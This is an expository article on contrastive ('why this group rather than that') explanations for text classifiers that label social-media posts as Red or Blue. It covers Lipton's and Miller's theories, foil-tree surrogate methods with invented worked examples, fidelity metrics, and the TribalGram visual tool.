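# Contrastive explanations for text classifiers that predict group membership

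## What a contrastive explanation of a group prediction is

A text classifier is a program that assigns a piece of writing to one of a fixed set of categories. Some classifiers predict which group an author belongs to, such as liberals or conservatives, from a single social-media post. A contrastive explanation of such a prediction answers the question "why this group rather than that one?" Philosophers developed the idea for ordinary events, such as fires and famines, well before anyone applied it to software.

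Take an invented tweet about gun laws:

> Folks, another gun law won't stop criminals. Lock up the ones breaking the laws we already have and leave law-abiding owners alone.

Suppose a classifier labels this tweet "Red" (conservative) rather than "Blue" (liberal), and somebody asks why. They might be told that the tweet is about guns, that it opposes new gun laws, that it opens with "Folks", that conservatives tend to think this way, or that the author is a conservative. All five answers could be true, but most would still be poor explanations. Plenty of liberals tweet about guns, so the topic alone does little to separate Red from Blue. The classifier's only input was the tweet's twenty-two words, so it can't have based the label on the author's actual politics. And how conservatives tend to think may have nothing to do with what the classifier computed.

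A rationale is the reason a person or program gives for one prediction. It can be a rule, a set of highlighted words, an edit to the post or a plain sentence.

### From words to a group

Most neural classifiers share the layout that *Contrastive Explanations for Model Interpretability* (Jacovi, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2021) describes. An encoder, which is the bulk of the network, turns the text into a long list of numbers, h. A final layer holds one row of weights, w, for each group. A group's raw score, or logit, is found by multiplying h by the group's row, entry by entry, and adding up the products. For Red, the logit is w(Red) · h. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the sum of the results. The classifier predicts the group with the highest probability.

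Suppose there are three groups, and the tweet gets logits of 2.0 for Red, 1.5 for Libertarian and 0.5 for Blue. Softmax converts these to roughly 55%, 33% and 12%. Adding ten to all three logits would not change these percentages, so a logit is meaningful only relative to other logits. Whether Red ranks above Blue depends only on their two logits.

The classifier learns its weights from posts already labeled by group, so the meaning of its predictions depends on how researchers assigned those labels. They can use self-descriptions, such as a profile that says the user is conservative. They can infer the group from the accounts a user follows, since someone who follows mostly conservative politicians is probably conservative too. Or they can ask annotators to read posts and judge them. The first two methods label the account, and every post inherits that label, even posts unrelated to politics.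 Annotators label posts by how they read, and may guess wrong about the author. "Red" therefore means something like "sent by a self-described conservative" in one dataset and "sounds conservative to annotators" in another, and a rationale explains the prediction only in the sense used by the training labels.

Explaining one prediction is also different from describing the whole model. Miller (2018), in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed over 250 publications from the social sciences and separated "everyday" explanations of why a particular event or decision happened from explanations of general relationships, such as those in science. A flag emoji might be the strongest sign of Red that a classifier learned from a million tweets. That fact helps describe the model, but it doesn't explain the prediction for a tweet without a flag. Printing out every multiplication the network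 performed wouldn't help either. Miller calls that causal attribution, which gives the causes but leaves the person who asked to find the explanation among them.

### Fact and foil

Miller takes the terms "fact" and "foil" from the philosopher Peter Lipton. The fact is the event that occurred, and the foil is the event that did not occur but that the questioner compares with the fact. For a classifier, the fact is the group it predicted and the foil is one of the other groups.

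People often leave the foil out of a why-question. Someone who asks "Why did Elizabeth open the door?" might want to know why she opened it rather than leaving it shut, opening the window, or letting Michael open it. "Because she was hot" is a good answer if the foil is leaving the door shut, but not if it is turning on the air conditioning, since being hot would explain that equally well.

The foil also determines what an explanation leaves out. Jacovi and colleagues give the example of a hiring decision. One cause of the company hiring Person X is that X applied for the job, but X would also have applied if the company had decided not to hire them, so people don't mention the application. If the question is why the company hired X rather than Y, the explanation also leaves out a college degree that both of them hold.

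Lipton's *Contrastive Explanation* (1990) starts from the idea that to explain something is to give its cause. But everything has many causes. In *Making a Difference*, Lipton points out that oxygen and a spark both cause a fire, but normally only the spark explains it. Which cause explains an event can also vary from person to person. An Indian peasant may blame a famine on drought, while a World Health Organization official blames the government for not keeping food reserves. Lipton suggests that they are answering different questions. The drought explains why there was a famine this year rather than in other years, while the missing reserves explain why there was a famine in India rather than in other countries.

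Lipton's difference condition says that a contrastive explanation must cite a cause of the fact, and that this cause must have no counterpart in the history of the foil. If Johnson took steroids, that explains why he won the race rather than a runner who took none, but not why he won rather than another runner who was also on steroids.

The philosopher David Lewis had proposed, slightly differently, that the explanation should cite a cause of the fact that would not have caused the foil, had the foil happened. For example, Lewis went to Monash rather than Oxford in 1979 because Monash invited him, and an invitation to Monash would not have caused a trip to Oxford. Lipton replies that if Oxford had invited him too, Monash's invitation would still pass Lewis's test but would no longer explain the choice. Similarly, a phrase that moves a tweet's prediction toward Red does not explain "Red rather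 than Blue" if another phrase in the tweet moves it equally far toward Blue. Something else must then explain why the classifier predicted Red.

Now put three foils to the gun-law tweet, assuming a classifier that has learned roughly what one would hope:

| Question | What answers it | What does not |
|---|---|---|
| Why Red rather than Blue? | It opposes new gun laws | It is about gun laws |
| Why Red rather than Libertarian? | It wants more people locked up | It opposes new gun laws |
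| Why Red rather than Not political? | It is about gun laws | Nothing that depends on taking a side |

Every row has the same tweet and the same prediction. Opposition to gun laws answers one question but doesn't help with the next, where the alternative is libertarian, because libertarians also tend to oppose gun laws. Jacovi and colleagues illustrate this with a short biography that a classifier labels "dentist". Its subject works at a medical center, which is a reason to predict dentist rather than accountant, but hardly a reason to predict dentist rather than surgeon.

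Lipton admits a gap in his account. The idea of a missing counterpart is easy to apply when there are two actual cases to compare, such as two runners, but harder when there is only one. For example, if the mercury in a thermometer rose rather than fell, the warmer air clearly made the difference, though there is no second thermometer in which the mercury fell. The same problem arises when a tweet is classified as Red rather than Blue, because there is only one tweet and no Blue version of it exists.

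Lipton's remarks on experiments suggest a way around this. Doctors who want to know why Smith fell ill compare Smith with Jones, who is healthy, but they would much rather compare Smith with Smith in a world where the illness never came. That comparison is impossible with a patient, but anyone who can run a classifier can change a phrase in the tweet and run it again. There is still the problem, which Lipton takes from Lewis, that questions running backward from effect to cause tend not to have one definite answer. We can't say, for example, what would have been different beforehand if Johnson had not won. Similarly, if the tweet had been classified as Blue, any of many rewrites might have been the reason. Naming the foil reduces the number of possible rewrites but usually still leaves more than one.

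### Rather than what, and compared with whom

Jeroen Van Bouwel and Erik Weber, in work that Miller summarises, sort contrastive questions by what the questioner compares. Applied to tweets, their three kinds look like this:

- A P-contrast compares two properties of one object. Why is this tweet Red rather than Blue?
- An O-contrast compares two objects. Why is tweet X Red, while tweet Y is Blue?
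- A T-contrast compares one object at two times. Why did this account come out Blue in 2019 and Red today?

They also allow for plain-fact questions, which have no foil and which people ask out of curiosity about how something came about. Most of the researchers Miller reviews disagree, and hold that every why-question has a foil, stated or implied. Whether people actually explain things that way is partly a question for psychologists. When a T-contrast involves a classifier, the text may not explain the difference. If an old tweet's label changes after engineers retrain the model, the tweet's wording is the same, so the explanation must lie in the training.

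The O-contrast is the easiest to get wrong. Weber and Van Bouwel (2009), in *Causation, Unification, and the Adequacy of Explanations of Facts*, invent two neighbouring cities that have always had cholera outbreaks at the same time, after heavy rain. One summer, heavy rain falls on both, but only Miasma City has an outbreak. Koch City had just finished a sewage system. They argue that this difference is a good explanation provided that people could have built a sewage system in Miasma City too, and that there is separate evidence that sewers prevent cholera. Finding a difference between the cities is not enough, since not every difference is a cause. Any two tweets differ in dozens of ways, from their length to their punctuation, and most of those differences will not have affected the label.

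The questions "why is X Red rather than Blue?" and "why is X Red while Y is Blue?" can have different answers. Let X be the gun-law tweet and let Y be "Background checks save lives. Pass the bill. #EndGunViolence". Suppose the classifier labeled Y Blue almost entirely because of the hashtag. Then any answer to the second question should mention the hashtag, because Y has it and X doesn't. But adding the hashtag to the end of X might well leave X Red, because everything else in the tweet still favors Red. X is Red rather than Blue because it opposes new gun laws, and a reader who saw only the pair could easily miss that.

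Miller later formalized this distinction using structural equation models, and McAreavey and Liu (2023) restate the result in *Modifications of the Miller definition of contrastive (counterfactual) explanations*. In these models, each equation determines one variable's value from the values of others. An intervention overrides an equation and sets its variable directly. In the counterfactual version of the definition, the contrast case is false, as in the question about one tweet, where X is not Blue. In the bi-factual version, the contrast case is true, as in the question about two tweets, where Y is Blue.

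In the counterfactual version, a contrastive cause pairs a variable's actual value with another value it could have had. The actual value must be at least part of a cause of the fact. The other value must be at least part of a cause of the foil in some situation that an intervention could bring about. The two values must differ, which is Lipton's difference condition, and the pair should cover as many variables as these rules permit.

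A toy classifier illustrates the definition. It checks whether a tweet opposes new gun laws and whether it calls for tougher punishment. It labels the tweet Red if it does both, Libertarian if it only opposes the laws, and Blue if it doesn't oppose them. The gun-law tweet does both, so its label is Red.

With Blue as the foil, the pair "opposes the laws / does not oppose them" qualifies because opposing them is a cause of Red and not opposing them would be a cause of Blue. The call for punishment is also a cause of Red, since without it the label would be Libertarian, but it does not qualify because no change to it could produce Blue. With Libertarian as the foil, the call for punishment qualifies and opposition to the laws does not, because a tweet must also oppose the laws to be labeled Libertarian.

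Miller's definition of a full explanation also takes the listener into account. The listener considers a set of situations possible, and the explanation has to tell them something they did not already know. Miller built on an early definition of explanation by Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl, which Halpern has since revised. In one of the standard test cases, lightning alone is enough to start a forest fire, and a dropped match is enough only if somebody has spilled benzine. The listener already knows that lightning struck, and that there was benzine if there was a match. Under the early definition, "lightning" is not an explanation of the fire, but "lightning and no benzine" is. Halpern's revision rules out such unnecessary details, but it accepts the match as an explanation without the benzine. A third definition, by Borner, requires the explanation to include the benzine. McAreavey and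 Liu show that Miller's definition has the same faults as the early one, and they rebuild it in two versions, one based on Halpern's revision and the other on Borner's definition.

Posts often contain overlapping causes for a prediction, as in the forest fire example. The gun-law tweet objects to new laws in its first sentence and defends gun owners in its second, and either sentence might have been enough for the classifier to predict Red. A definition of explanation that adds irrelevant detail or omits half of a joint cause would produce rationales with the same faults.

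### Faithful and plausible

These definitions all start from the true causes of the prediction, but a rationale shown to a user is not guaranteed to reflect those causes. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, separate faithfulness from plausibility, which researchers had often conflated. Faithfulness is how accurately a rationale reflects the process that led to the output, and plausibility is how convincing it looks to people. A rationale can be convincing even when the prediction is wrong, and *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) defines plausibility to allow for this.

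Suppose that many of the Red tweets in the training data came from a few talk-radio hosts who like to open with "Folks", and that the classifier learned to associate the word with Red. Deleting "Folks" from the gun-law tweet flips the label to Blue, while deleting any other word leaves it Red. A second program, trained to write explanations by imitating reasons that people gave, produces "The tweet opposes new gun laws and defends gun owners." Most readers would accept this explanation, and it has the right contrastive form because it names a view that conservatives tend to hold and liberals tend not to. But it is unrelated to why the classifier chose Red, and the faithful rationale, that the tweet said "Folks", looks ridiculous.

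Jacovi and Goldberg describe the same arrangement as the second program, a separate text generator trained on human explanations, as their example of plausibility with no guarantee of faithfulness. What such a generator writes is closer to what Miller calls a justification, which tells people why a decision is a good one without necessarily describing how the system reached it. Jacovi and Goldberg worry about a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a convincing reason for it, and assumes the model used that reason. They suggest that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst possible case in that setting. The concern has grown with language models. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) warns that fluent explanations can hide spurious correlations, and the use of "Folks" to predict group membership would be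 an example.

Faithfulness also comes in degrees. Any rationale short enough to read leaves out most of what the network did, so Jacovi and Goldberg argue that researchers should ask whether a method is faithful enough for a given model, task or kind of input, rather than look for a single counterexample to disprove it. They also argue that people can't tell whether a rationale is faithful by reading it, because anyone who understood the model well enough to check would not have needed the rationale.

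## Finding the rule that separates two groups with a decision tree

Nobody can tell whether a rationale is faithful just by reading it, so it is sensible to start with how the classifier labels a range of similar posts. One approach is to train a surrogate, a simple model that imitates a complex one, and read the explanation from the surrogate. Decision trees are a popular choice. A decision tree sorts items by a series of yes/no questions, where each answer determines the next question. Each question is at a decision node, starting with the root, and every path ends at a leaf, which holds a label. The reason for an item's label is the list of answers on its path.

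That list explains why a tweet is Red, but not why it is Red rather than Blue. To explain the contrast, van der Waa, Robeer and colleagues (2018), in *Contrastive Explanations with Local Foil Trees*, train a small decision tree, called a foil tree, to recognize the foil (here, Blue). They mainly wanted shorter explanations. Methods that score every feature by its importance produce either a long list or one with an arbitrary cutoff. Comparing the list for the fact (Red) with the list for the foil doesn't solve this, because a feature can have the same rank in both while the model uses it in entirely different ways. Van der Waa and colleagues instead subtract the rules that lead to the fact from the rules that lead to the foil.

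### Eight steps from a tweet to a rule

Suppose a classifier assigns the earlier gun-law tweet to one of only two groups, Red or Blue, and a separate program scores tweets on three attributes. Dominance is how forceful and in control the writer sounds, and Valence is how positive the tone is, both from -1 to 1. Fairness is "yes" if the tweet appeals to fairness and "no" otherwise. The gun-law tweet gets a Dominance of 0.10, a Valence of -0.30 and a "no" for Fairness. These scores, and the tree below, are invented.

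1. **Retrieve the fact.** The classifier labels the tweet Red.
2. **Identify the foil.** The user can name it, or the program can take the second most likely group. Here it is Blue.
3. **Generate or sample local data.** The program collects posts and runs the classifier on each one to get its label.
4. **Train the tree.** The tree learns to separate Blue from everything else. Posts that resemble the gun-law tweet get more weight in training, so the tree fits best in that neighborhood.

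The tree might come out like this:

- Is Dominance above 0.20?
  - Yes: is Valence above -0.40?
    - Yes: Blue
    - No: Red
  - No: does the tweet appeal to fairness?
    - Yes: Blue
    - No: Red

5. **Locate the fact leaf**, which is where the tweet ends up. Its Dominance is not above 0.20 and it doesn't appeal to fairness, so it lands in the last Red leaf.
6. **Locate a foil leaf.** The program picks the Blue leaf with the fewest decision nodes between it and the fact leaf. The Blue leaf under the fairness question has one node in between, and the other Blue leaf has three.
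7. **Compute the difference.** Both leaves require a Dominance of 0.20 or less, so that condition drops out. They need different answers to the fairness question, so that one stays. If several remaining conditions concern the same attribute, the program merges them.
8. **Construct the explanation.** A text template turns the remainder into "Red rather than Blue because it does not appeal to fairness."

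The labels in step 3 have to come from the classifier. If a liberal wrote a post that the classifier labels Red, the post goes into the tree's training data as Red. Otherwise the tree would describe how liberals and conservatives write instead of how the classifier labels posts.

Step 3 is also harder for posts than for the tables of numbers that van der Waa and colleagues worked with. With a table, a program can generate new rows, for example by drawing each value from a normal distribution, and the model can label them. But a text classifier takes words as input, so it can't label a row that contains only scores, such as a Dominance of 0.21. Somebody first has to find or write a tweet with that score, so in practice a tree built on attributes like these needs real posts.

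The sample can also miss the boundary between the groups. If every post near the tweet is Red, the tree has a single leaf, which agrees with the classifier on the whole sample but offers no contrast. *Local Rule-Based Explanations of Black Box Decision Systems* (Guidotti, Monreale and colleagues, 2018) describes LORE, a related method from the same year that guards against this. LORE starts with copies of the case to be explained and alters them at random over ten generations, keeping the altered versions most similar to the original. It does this once for cases that keep the original label and once for cases that get a different one, then trains a tree on both sets.

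In their tests, van der Waa and colleagues always used the second most likely class as the foil, and they concede that this may not be the contrast the user has in mind. Herbold, Sadeghi and Vogelsang (2024), in *Generating Context-Aware Contrastive Explanations in Rule-based Systems*, tried to predict the foil for home automation, where a user might wonder why the air conditioning came on instead of the fan. Their program ranks the rules that the user could have expected, based on how similar a rule's conditions are to those of the rule that fired, whether the user wrote the rule, how often it fires, and how often the system has explained it before. They showed that this was feasible in four test scenarios. A tweet classifier has no such history with its users, so asking them for the foil is probably better.

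### Several rules can be true of the same tree

The explanation "because its Dominance is not above 0.20" is just as true of this tree as "because it does not appeal to fairness". If the tweet's Dominance rose from 0.10 to 0.21 and nothing else changed, the tree would test Valence next, and the tweet would land in a Blue leaf because its Valence of -0.30 is above -0.40. The program gave the fairness answer only because its search rule counts the nodes between leaves.

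Lewis's point about backward questions applies here, even when the foil is named. A user who sees one explanation won't know that another was available, or that a programmer's choice of search rule determined which one appeared.

Van der Waa and colleagues noted that the nearest foil leaf, which their rule selects, may cover very few cases or have a high error rate. Suppose the nearest Blue leaf, under the fairness question, contains ten sampled posts, of which the classifier labeled only six Blue. The other Blue leaf contains 200, of which the classifier labeled 190 Blue. The nearest leaf is then a poor guide to what the classifier does.

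They suggest fixing this by giving each branch of the tree a weight and finding the route from the fact leaf to a foil leaf that has the lowest total weight. In their own tests every branch had a weight of one, which is the same as picking the nearest leaf. If routes to inaccurate leaves have higher weights, the program may choose a leaf that is further away. They don't prescribe a formula, but a simple one would add 0.10 per branch to the error rate of the foil leaf. The route to the fairness leaf has two branches, so its total is 0.20 + 0.40 = 0.60. The route to the other Blue leaf has four, so its total is 0.40 + 0.05 = 0.45, and the program now picks that leaf.

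The new rationale is that a Blue tweet would have a Dominance above 0.20 and a Valence above -0.40. It is longer and holds for many more posts. But the tweet's Valence is already above -0.40, so the Valence condition doesn't distinguish it from a Blue tweet. Step 7 doesn't remove this condition because it removes only what the two paths share, and the path to the fact leaf has no Valence question. By Lipton's difference condition, the Valence condition shouldn't be in the explanation.

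Robeer (2018) documents the package that accompanies the method in *Contrastive and counterfactual explanations for machine learning (ML)*. Users can choose the closest leaf, the leaf with the most foil cases, the most informative leaf or a random leaf. In this example, choosing the leaf with the most foil cases would also select the leaf with 200 posts.

Other researchers choose among the leaves differently:

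- Guidotti and colleagues count only the conditions that the case itself fails. The tweet fails one condition on each route to Blue, so there is a tie, and LORE returns both rules. In their own example, a bank refuses a loan to a 22-year-old clerk with an income of 800. The tree would have granted it if the income were above 900, or if the applicant had a different kind of job. LORE reports both and drops two other routes that would need two changes each.
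- Stepin, Alonso and colleagues, in *Generation and Evaluation of Factual and Counterfactual Explanations for Decision Trees*, object that foil trees and LORE have no measure of relevance for rival rules about the same foil. They write out every condition in the tree, mark which ones each path contains, and count the mismatches between the fact's path and each candidate. In the worked tree the fairness leaf has two mismatches and the other Blue leaf has four, so fairness wins. They break ties at random.
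- *Explanations Go Linear* (2025) begins with real training cases. It ranks the cases that the surrogate tree labels differently by their similarity to the case in question, then picks the rules that change the fewest conditions. It also returns the training cases behind those rules, so a user can look at an actual example.

*REASONX* (State, Ruggieri and Turini, 2026) leaves more of the choice to the user. The tool turns each path of a tree into a set of linear constraints, and the user can add more. For example, the user can set a minimum confidence for the leaf. When the tree is a surrogate, confidence is the estimated probability that the original model gives the same label. A minimum of 0.95, a level used in the paper's examples, excludes the fairness leaf and leaves only the leaf with 200 posts. The user can also require that an attribute stay the same. Holding Dominance fixed leaves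 only the fairness rule, and applying both restrictions leaves no rule.

REASONX can also look for the smallest total change. By that measure, changing Dominance is a much smaller change, since it has to rise by just over 0.10, while adding an appeal to fairness counts as a change of 1. But the two features are on unrelated scales, so it's hard to say which is the smaller change to a tweet. The table compares the results for the gun-law tweet.

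| How the program chooses | What would have made the tweet Blue |
|---|---|
| Fewest nodes between leaves (van der Waa and colleagues) | An appeal to fairness |
| Fewest mismatches between paths (Stepin and colleagues) | An appeal to fairness |
| Fewest conditions the tweet fails (Guidotti and colleagues) | Either an appeal to fairness or more Dominance |
| Only leaves with at least 0.95 confidence (State and colleagues) | More Dominance |

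Every row uses the same tree and the same tweet, so a rationale from a tree should be reported with the rule used to select it, or at least with the other rationales that were nearly as good.

### Why the reverse question can have a different answer

The reason a Red tweet is Red rather than Blue may not be the reverse of the reason a Blue tweet is Blue rather than Red. In the worked tree, a Red tweet can be Red rather than Blue because it doesn't appeal to fairness. A second tweet, with a Dominance of 0.30, a Valence of -0.10 and no appeal to fairness, is Blue. Its nearest Red leaf is the one under the Valence question, so it is Blue rather than Red because its Valence is above -0.40.

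That example used one tree for both questions. Van der Waa and colleagues train a separate tree for each, because they treat the foil as the class of interest and compare everything else with it. The tree for "why Red rather than Blue?" separates Blue posts from all others, and the tree for "why Blue rather than Red?" separates Red posts from all others. With only two groups this is the same division, and the trees differ mainly because each concentrates on posts near a different tweet. With Libertarian as a third group, the Libertarian posts join the Red posts in the first tree and the Blue posts in the second, so the two trees may use quite different tests. Even if the trees were similar, the subtraction in step 7 would run in opposite directions.

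The third group also changes what the rule explains. Every leaf in the first tree is either "Blue" or "not Blue", so the tree doesn't separate Red from Libertarian. It explains only why the gun-law tweet is not Blue, and a Libertarian tweet that landed in the same leaf would get the same rationale. That may be enough for someone who expected Blue, but explaining why the tweet is Red in particular would require more foils, with a tree for each.

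### Fidelity and what the tests measured

These rules describe the tree, so their value depends on how well the tree copies the classifier. Fidelity is how often a surrogate gives the same output as the model it imitates, while accuracy is how often its output matches the true labels. If the classifier wrongly labels a liberal's tweet Red, a tree that also labels it Red gains fidelity but loses accuracy.

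Van der Waa and colleagues measure both with the F1 score, which combines two proportions. Suppose the classifier labels 40 of 100 test posts Blue. The tree labels 38 posts Blue, and 36 of those are among the classifier's 40. Precision is the share of the tree's Blue labels that match the classifier's, 36/38. Recall is the share of the classifier's Blue labels that the tree finds, 36/40. F1 is their harmonic mean:

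F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 0.92

Simple agreement would be 94%, since the two disagree on six posts. Agreement and F1 can differ widely when the foil is rare. If the classifier labels only five of 100 posts Blue, a tree that never predicts Blue agrees with it 95% of the time, but its F1 for Blue is zero and it can't explain anything about Blue.

Van der Waa and colleagues tested the method on three small public datasets. They trained a random forest, a logistic regression, a support vector machine and a neural network on each, and repeated the measurements three times because building a foil tree involves some randomness. The table gives the range over the four models.

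| Dataset | Cases | Features | Mean rule length | Fidelity | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iris flowers | 150 | 4 | 1.32 to 1.94 | 0.87 to 0.97 | 0.87 to 0.96 |
| Diabetes | 769 | 9 | 0.98 to 1.66 | 0.94 to 0.99 | 0.94 to 0.99 |
| Heart disease | 297 | 13 | 1.19 to 1.56 | 0.86 to 0.99 | 0.86 to 0.99 |

The rules were short, averaging 1.33 conditions over all twelve combinations. The average fidelity was 0.93, meaning the trees mostly agreed with the models, and the average accuracy was 0.92. An explanation took at most about a tenth of a second.

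I would still be careful with these numbers. None of the datasets contains text or has more than 13 features, while a description of even a short post could use hundreds. No users took part in these tests. Seven of the twelve models have a reported F1 of 1.00, including all four on the diabetes data, which is surprisingly good for a medical diagnosis. The usual version of that dataset has eight measurements plus a ninth column with the diagnosis, and the paper reports nine features, so the diagnosis may have been among the models' inputs.

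For three of the four diabetes models, the mean rule length was below one because the program sometimes found no difference between fact and foil. A non-empty rule has at least one condition, so a mean of 0.98 implies that at least about 2% of the explanations were empty. A sample without foil cases would produce an empty explanation, and so might a tree that misclassifies the explained case and puts it in a foil leaf. Guidotti and colleagues check for such misclassifications separately. In one of their comparisons, the tree gave the explained case the same label as the original model 96.6% of the time, so in about one case in thirty the explanation was for a label the model hadn't given.

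They also measure fidelity for the rule behind the fact and for the contrastive rules, using only the cases a rule covers. The average for the whole tree can be high even when one leaf is unreliable. In the worked example, the fairness leaf agrees with the classifier on six posts out of ten, but it holds so few posts that the tree as a whole could still score above 0.9. A user who gets the fairness rationale therefore needs the figure for that leaf. Even a perfect score would show only that the tree and the classifier give the same labels, which they could do for different reasons.

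Robeer's master's thesis on the same method, *Contrastive Explanation for Machine Learning* (2018), reports a fidelity of 94%, an accuracy of 88% and a mean length of 1.19 conditions, against 5.37 for explanations without a foil. The thesis also includes an experiment with 121 participants, who preferred the contrastive explanations, found them easier to understand and more informative, and were more willing to act on the decision. This is good evidence that people like short contrastive rules. It is also a reason to check the rules before showing them to users, since people would presumably be just as willing to act on a short rule from a bad leaf.

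### A printed example with its classes swapped

Van der Waa and colleagues illustrate the method with a short dialogue about an iris. The system classifies the flower as Setosa, and the user asks why it isn't Versicolor. The system answers that to be Versicolor, the flower would need narrower petals, at most 0.8 cm wide, and wider sepals, more than 3.3 cm wide.

The measurements show the opposite. All 50 Setosa flowers in the dataset have petals at most 0.6 cm wide, and all 50 Versicolor flowers have petals at least 1.0 cm wide. Most of the Setosa flowers have sepals wider than 3.3 cm, but only one Versicolor does. The rule therefore describes Setosa, and the dialogue makes sense if the flower was a Versicolor and the user asked why it wasn't a Setosa. Somebody most likely swapped the names when writing up the example. The mistake is easy to miss because the answer seems plausible to anyone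 who doesn't know irises.

The example in Robeer's documentation has the classes the right way around. The model predicts Setosa instead of Versicolor because the petal width is at most 0.868 cm and the sepal length at most 6.517 cm. Petal width alone separates the two species completely. Sepal length adds very little, since 42 of the 50 Versicolor flowers are also below that limit. Robeer interprets the rule to mean that both measurements would have to rise for the label to change, but only eight Versicolor flowers in the dataset exceed both limits. This looks like another case of the problem with small foil leaves.

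### Foil trees since 2018

Later work has mostly packaged or adapted the method, with little further testing. In *Privacy-Preserving Contrastive Explanations with Local Foil Trees*, Veugen, Kamphorst and Marcus (2022) train foil trees while keeping both the training data and the model private, and report that this preserves the quality of the explanations. This could be useful for classifying posts, since the training data may reveal people's politics.

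Robeer's original package is no longer actively maintained, according to a notice in Ecosyste.ms' *contrastiveexplanation* listing, which directs users to Explabox, a toolkit for text classifiers. Explabox's underlying text package, which Robeer (2021) presents in *Generic explainability architecture for text machine learning models*, includes foil trees among its methods for explaining a single prediction. *The Explabox* (2024) traces the toolkit to work at the Netherlands National Police, where staff analyze models repeatedly and different people need different kinds of explanation. Foil trees are therefore available for text, in software built for a setting where mistakes can be serious. But *The Explabox* reports no measurements of how well they explain text classifiers, and the results for flowers and medical records can't show this either.

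With text, the explanation also depends on which features the tree can use. A tree that splits on individual words could show that deleting "Folks" turns the gun-law tweet Blue. A tree limited to Dominance, Valence and Fairness will instead split on whichever of the three best tracks the classifier's labels for nearby texts, so the rationale will mention fairness or Dominance even if the classifier relied on "Folks".

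## Explaining single tweets: the TribalGram system

*Tribe or Not?* (Ahn, 2023) describes TribalGram, a system that explains tweets with a tree of this kind that splits on scored attributes instead of words. Ahn and four co-authors built it as a visual tool for analysts who study groups. They worried that group statistics lead people to overgeneralize about a group's members, so the tool also has a rationale view, which explains why a single tweet counts as Red or Blue.

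The rationale view shows a short rule and a set of highlighted phrases. The rule and the phrases come from different models, which may not agree.

### Seven attributes, coded by hand

The dataset contains 3,100 tweets about guns by 2,256 users. Ahn and colleagues labeled each user Red or Blue based on the accounts that user follows, and gave each tweet its author's label.

People then coded every tweet for seven attributes. Five are moral, such as whether the tweet appeals to fairness, and two, Valence and Dominance, are emotional. The invented tree for the gun-law tweet used three of the seven.

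Coders don't always agree about such things. In the first phase of the coding, their agreement ranged from a kappa of 0.32 to one of 0.88. Kappa measures how far two coders agree beyond what chance would produce:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two coders each mark 10 of 100 tweets as appeals to fairness, but only four tweets are on both lists. They agree on 88 tweets. If each had marked 10 tweets at random, they would agree on about 82, so kappa is (0.88 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.33, near the bottom of the reported range. The coders agree about most tweets because most plainly don't appeal to fairness, but each marked only four of the 10 tweets the other marked.

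This affects the rationales because a tree takes its attribute values as given. In the invented tree, changing the gun-law tweet's Fairness from "no" to "yes" moves it from a Red leaf to a Blue one. If two coders would disagree about that value, the tweet's label and rationale depend on who coded it. The coding also limits the tree's uses, since somebody has to score each new tweet before the tree can classify it.

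### Two questions, one rule

An analyst can use the rationale view to ask why a tweet is Red rather than Blue, or why tweet X is Red while tweet Y is Blue. These questions are, respectively, the P-contrast and the O-contrast from Van Bouwel and Weber's list.

For the first question, the rationale comes from the foil-tree method. With the invented tree, the analyst would read "Red rather than Blue because it does not appeal to fairness" without having to look at the tree itself.

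Answering the second question requires a second tweet, Y, and the answer can depend on which tweet is chosen. In a single tree, any two tweets that end up in different leaves follow the same path up to some node and then separate. Suppose Y is a Blue tweet that appeals to fairness and has a Dominance of 0.15. It separates from the gun-law tweet at the fairness node, so both questions have the same answer. If Y instead has a Dominance of 0.30, the two tweets separate at the root, and the answer to the second question is Dominance.

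### Choosing the tweet to compare

TribalGram picks a contrastive example, a real tweet from the foil group, by its similarity to the tweet being explained. It measures similarity with Gower distance, which can combine numeric and yes/no attributes. For a numeric attribute, the program divides the difference between the two tweets' values by the attribute's full range. For a yes/no attribute, the difference is 0 if the tweets match and 1 if they don't. The distance is the average of these differences.

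Valence and Dominance run from -1 to 1, so their range is 2. The gun-law tweet has a Dominance of 0.10, a Valence of -0.30 and no appeal to fairness. Take a Blue tweet with a Dominance of 0.15, a Valence of -0.20 and an appeal to fairness:

distance = (0.05/2 + 0.10/2 + 1) / 3 = 0.36

A second Blue tweet, with a Dominance of -0.50, a Valence of 0.40 and an appeal to fairness, is further away:

distance = (0.60/2 + 0.70/2 + 1) / 3 = 0.55

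The program would show the first one. (With all seven attributes, the program would divide by seven. If the tweets matched on the other four, the distances would be 0.15 and 0.24, so the first tweet would still be closer.) The first tweet is also more useful to the reader, because it has nearly the same tone as the gun-law tweet and differs mainly in fairness. The second tweet differs in all three attributes, so the reader couldn't tell which difference mattered.

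But the nearest Blue tweet doesn't always illustrate the rule. The previous tree had a Blue tweet with a Dominance of 0.30, a Valence of -0.10 and no appeal to fairness. Its distance from the gun-law tweet is 0.07, much less than either of the others, because a mismatch on a yes/no attribute counts as much as the whole distance from -1 to 1 on Dominance. An analyst who read "because it does not appeal to fairness" beside this example would see a Blue tweet that doesn't appeal to fairness either. To avoid this, the program has to search only the tweets in the Blue leaf that produced the rule.

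Gower distance also uses only the attributes the coders scored, so two tweets can be close on all seven and have no words in common.

### A separate network for the phrases

The highlighted phrases come from a bidirectional LSTM with attention, a neural network that reads the words of the tweet. An LSTM (long short-term memory network) reads a text one word at a time and updates a running summary. A bidirectional LSTM reads the text in both directions, so each word gets a list of numbers, its hidden state, that reflects the word and those around it.

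The attention layer then gives each word a score, and softmax turns the scores into weights that add up to 1. The network multiplies each hidden state by its weight and adds up the results:

h = α₁h₁ + α₂h₂ + … + αₙhₙ

Here αₜ is the weight of word t and hₜ is its hidden state. The final layer computes the logits for Red and Blue from h, so a word with a weight near zero contributes almost nothing at this step. This makes it natural to read the weights as importance and highlight the words with the largest weights.

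Ahn and colleagues trained the network to reduce a joint loss, which adds up its errors in predicting the group and the coded attributes. What a network learns for one task may help with another, but here joint training made little difference to the group predictions. The joint versions had accuracies between 0.793 and 0.814, compared with 0.805 for a baseline trained on the group alone, so all the versions mislabel roughly one tweet in five. Even if all 3,100 tweets had served as test cases, an accuracy of 0.80 would have a standard error of about 0.007, so most of the spread in accuracy could be chance.

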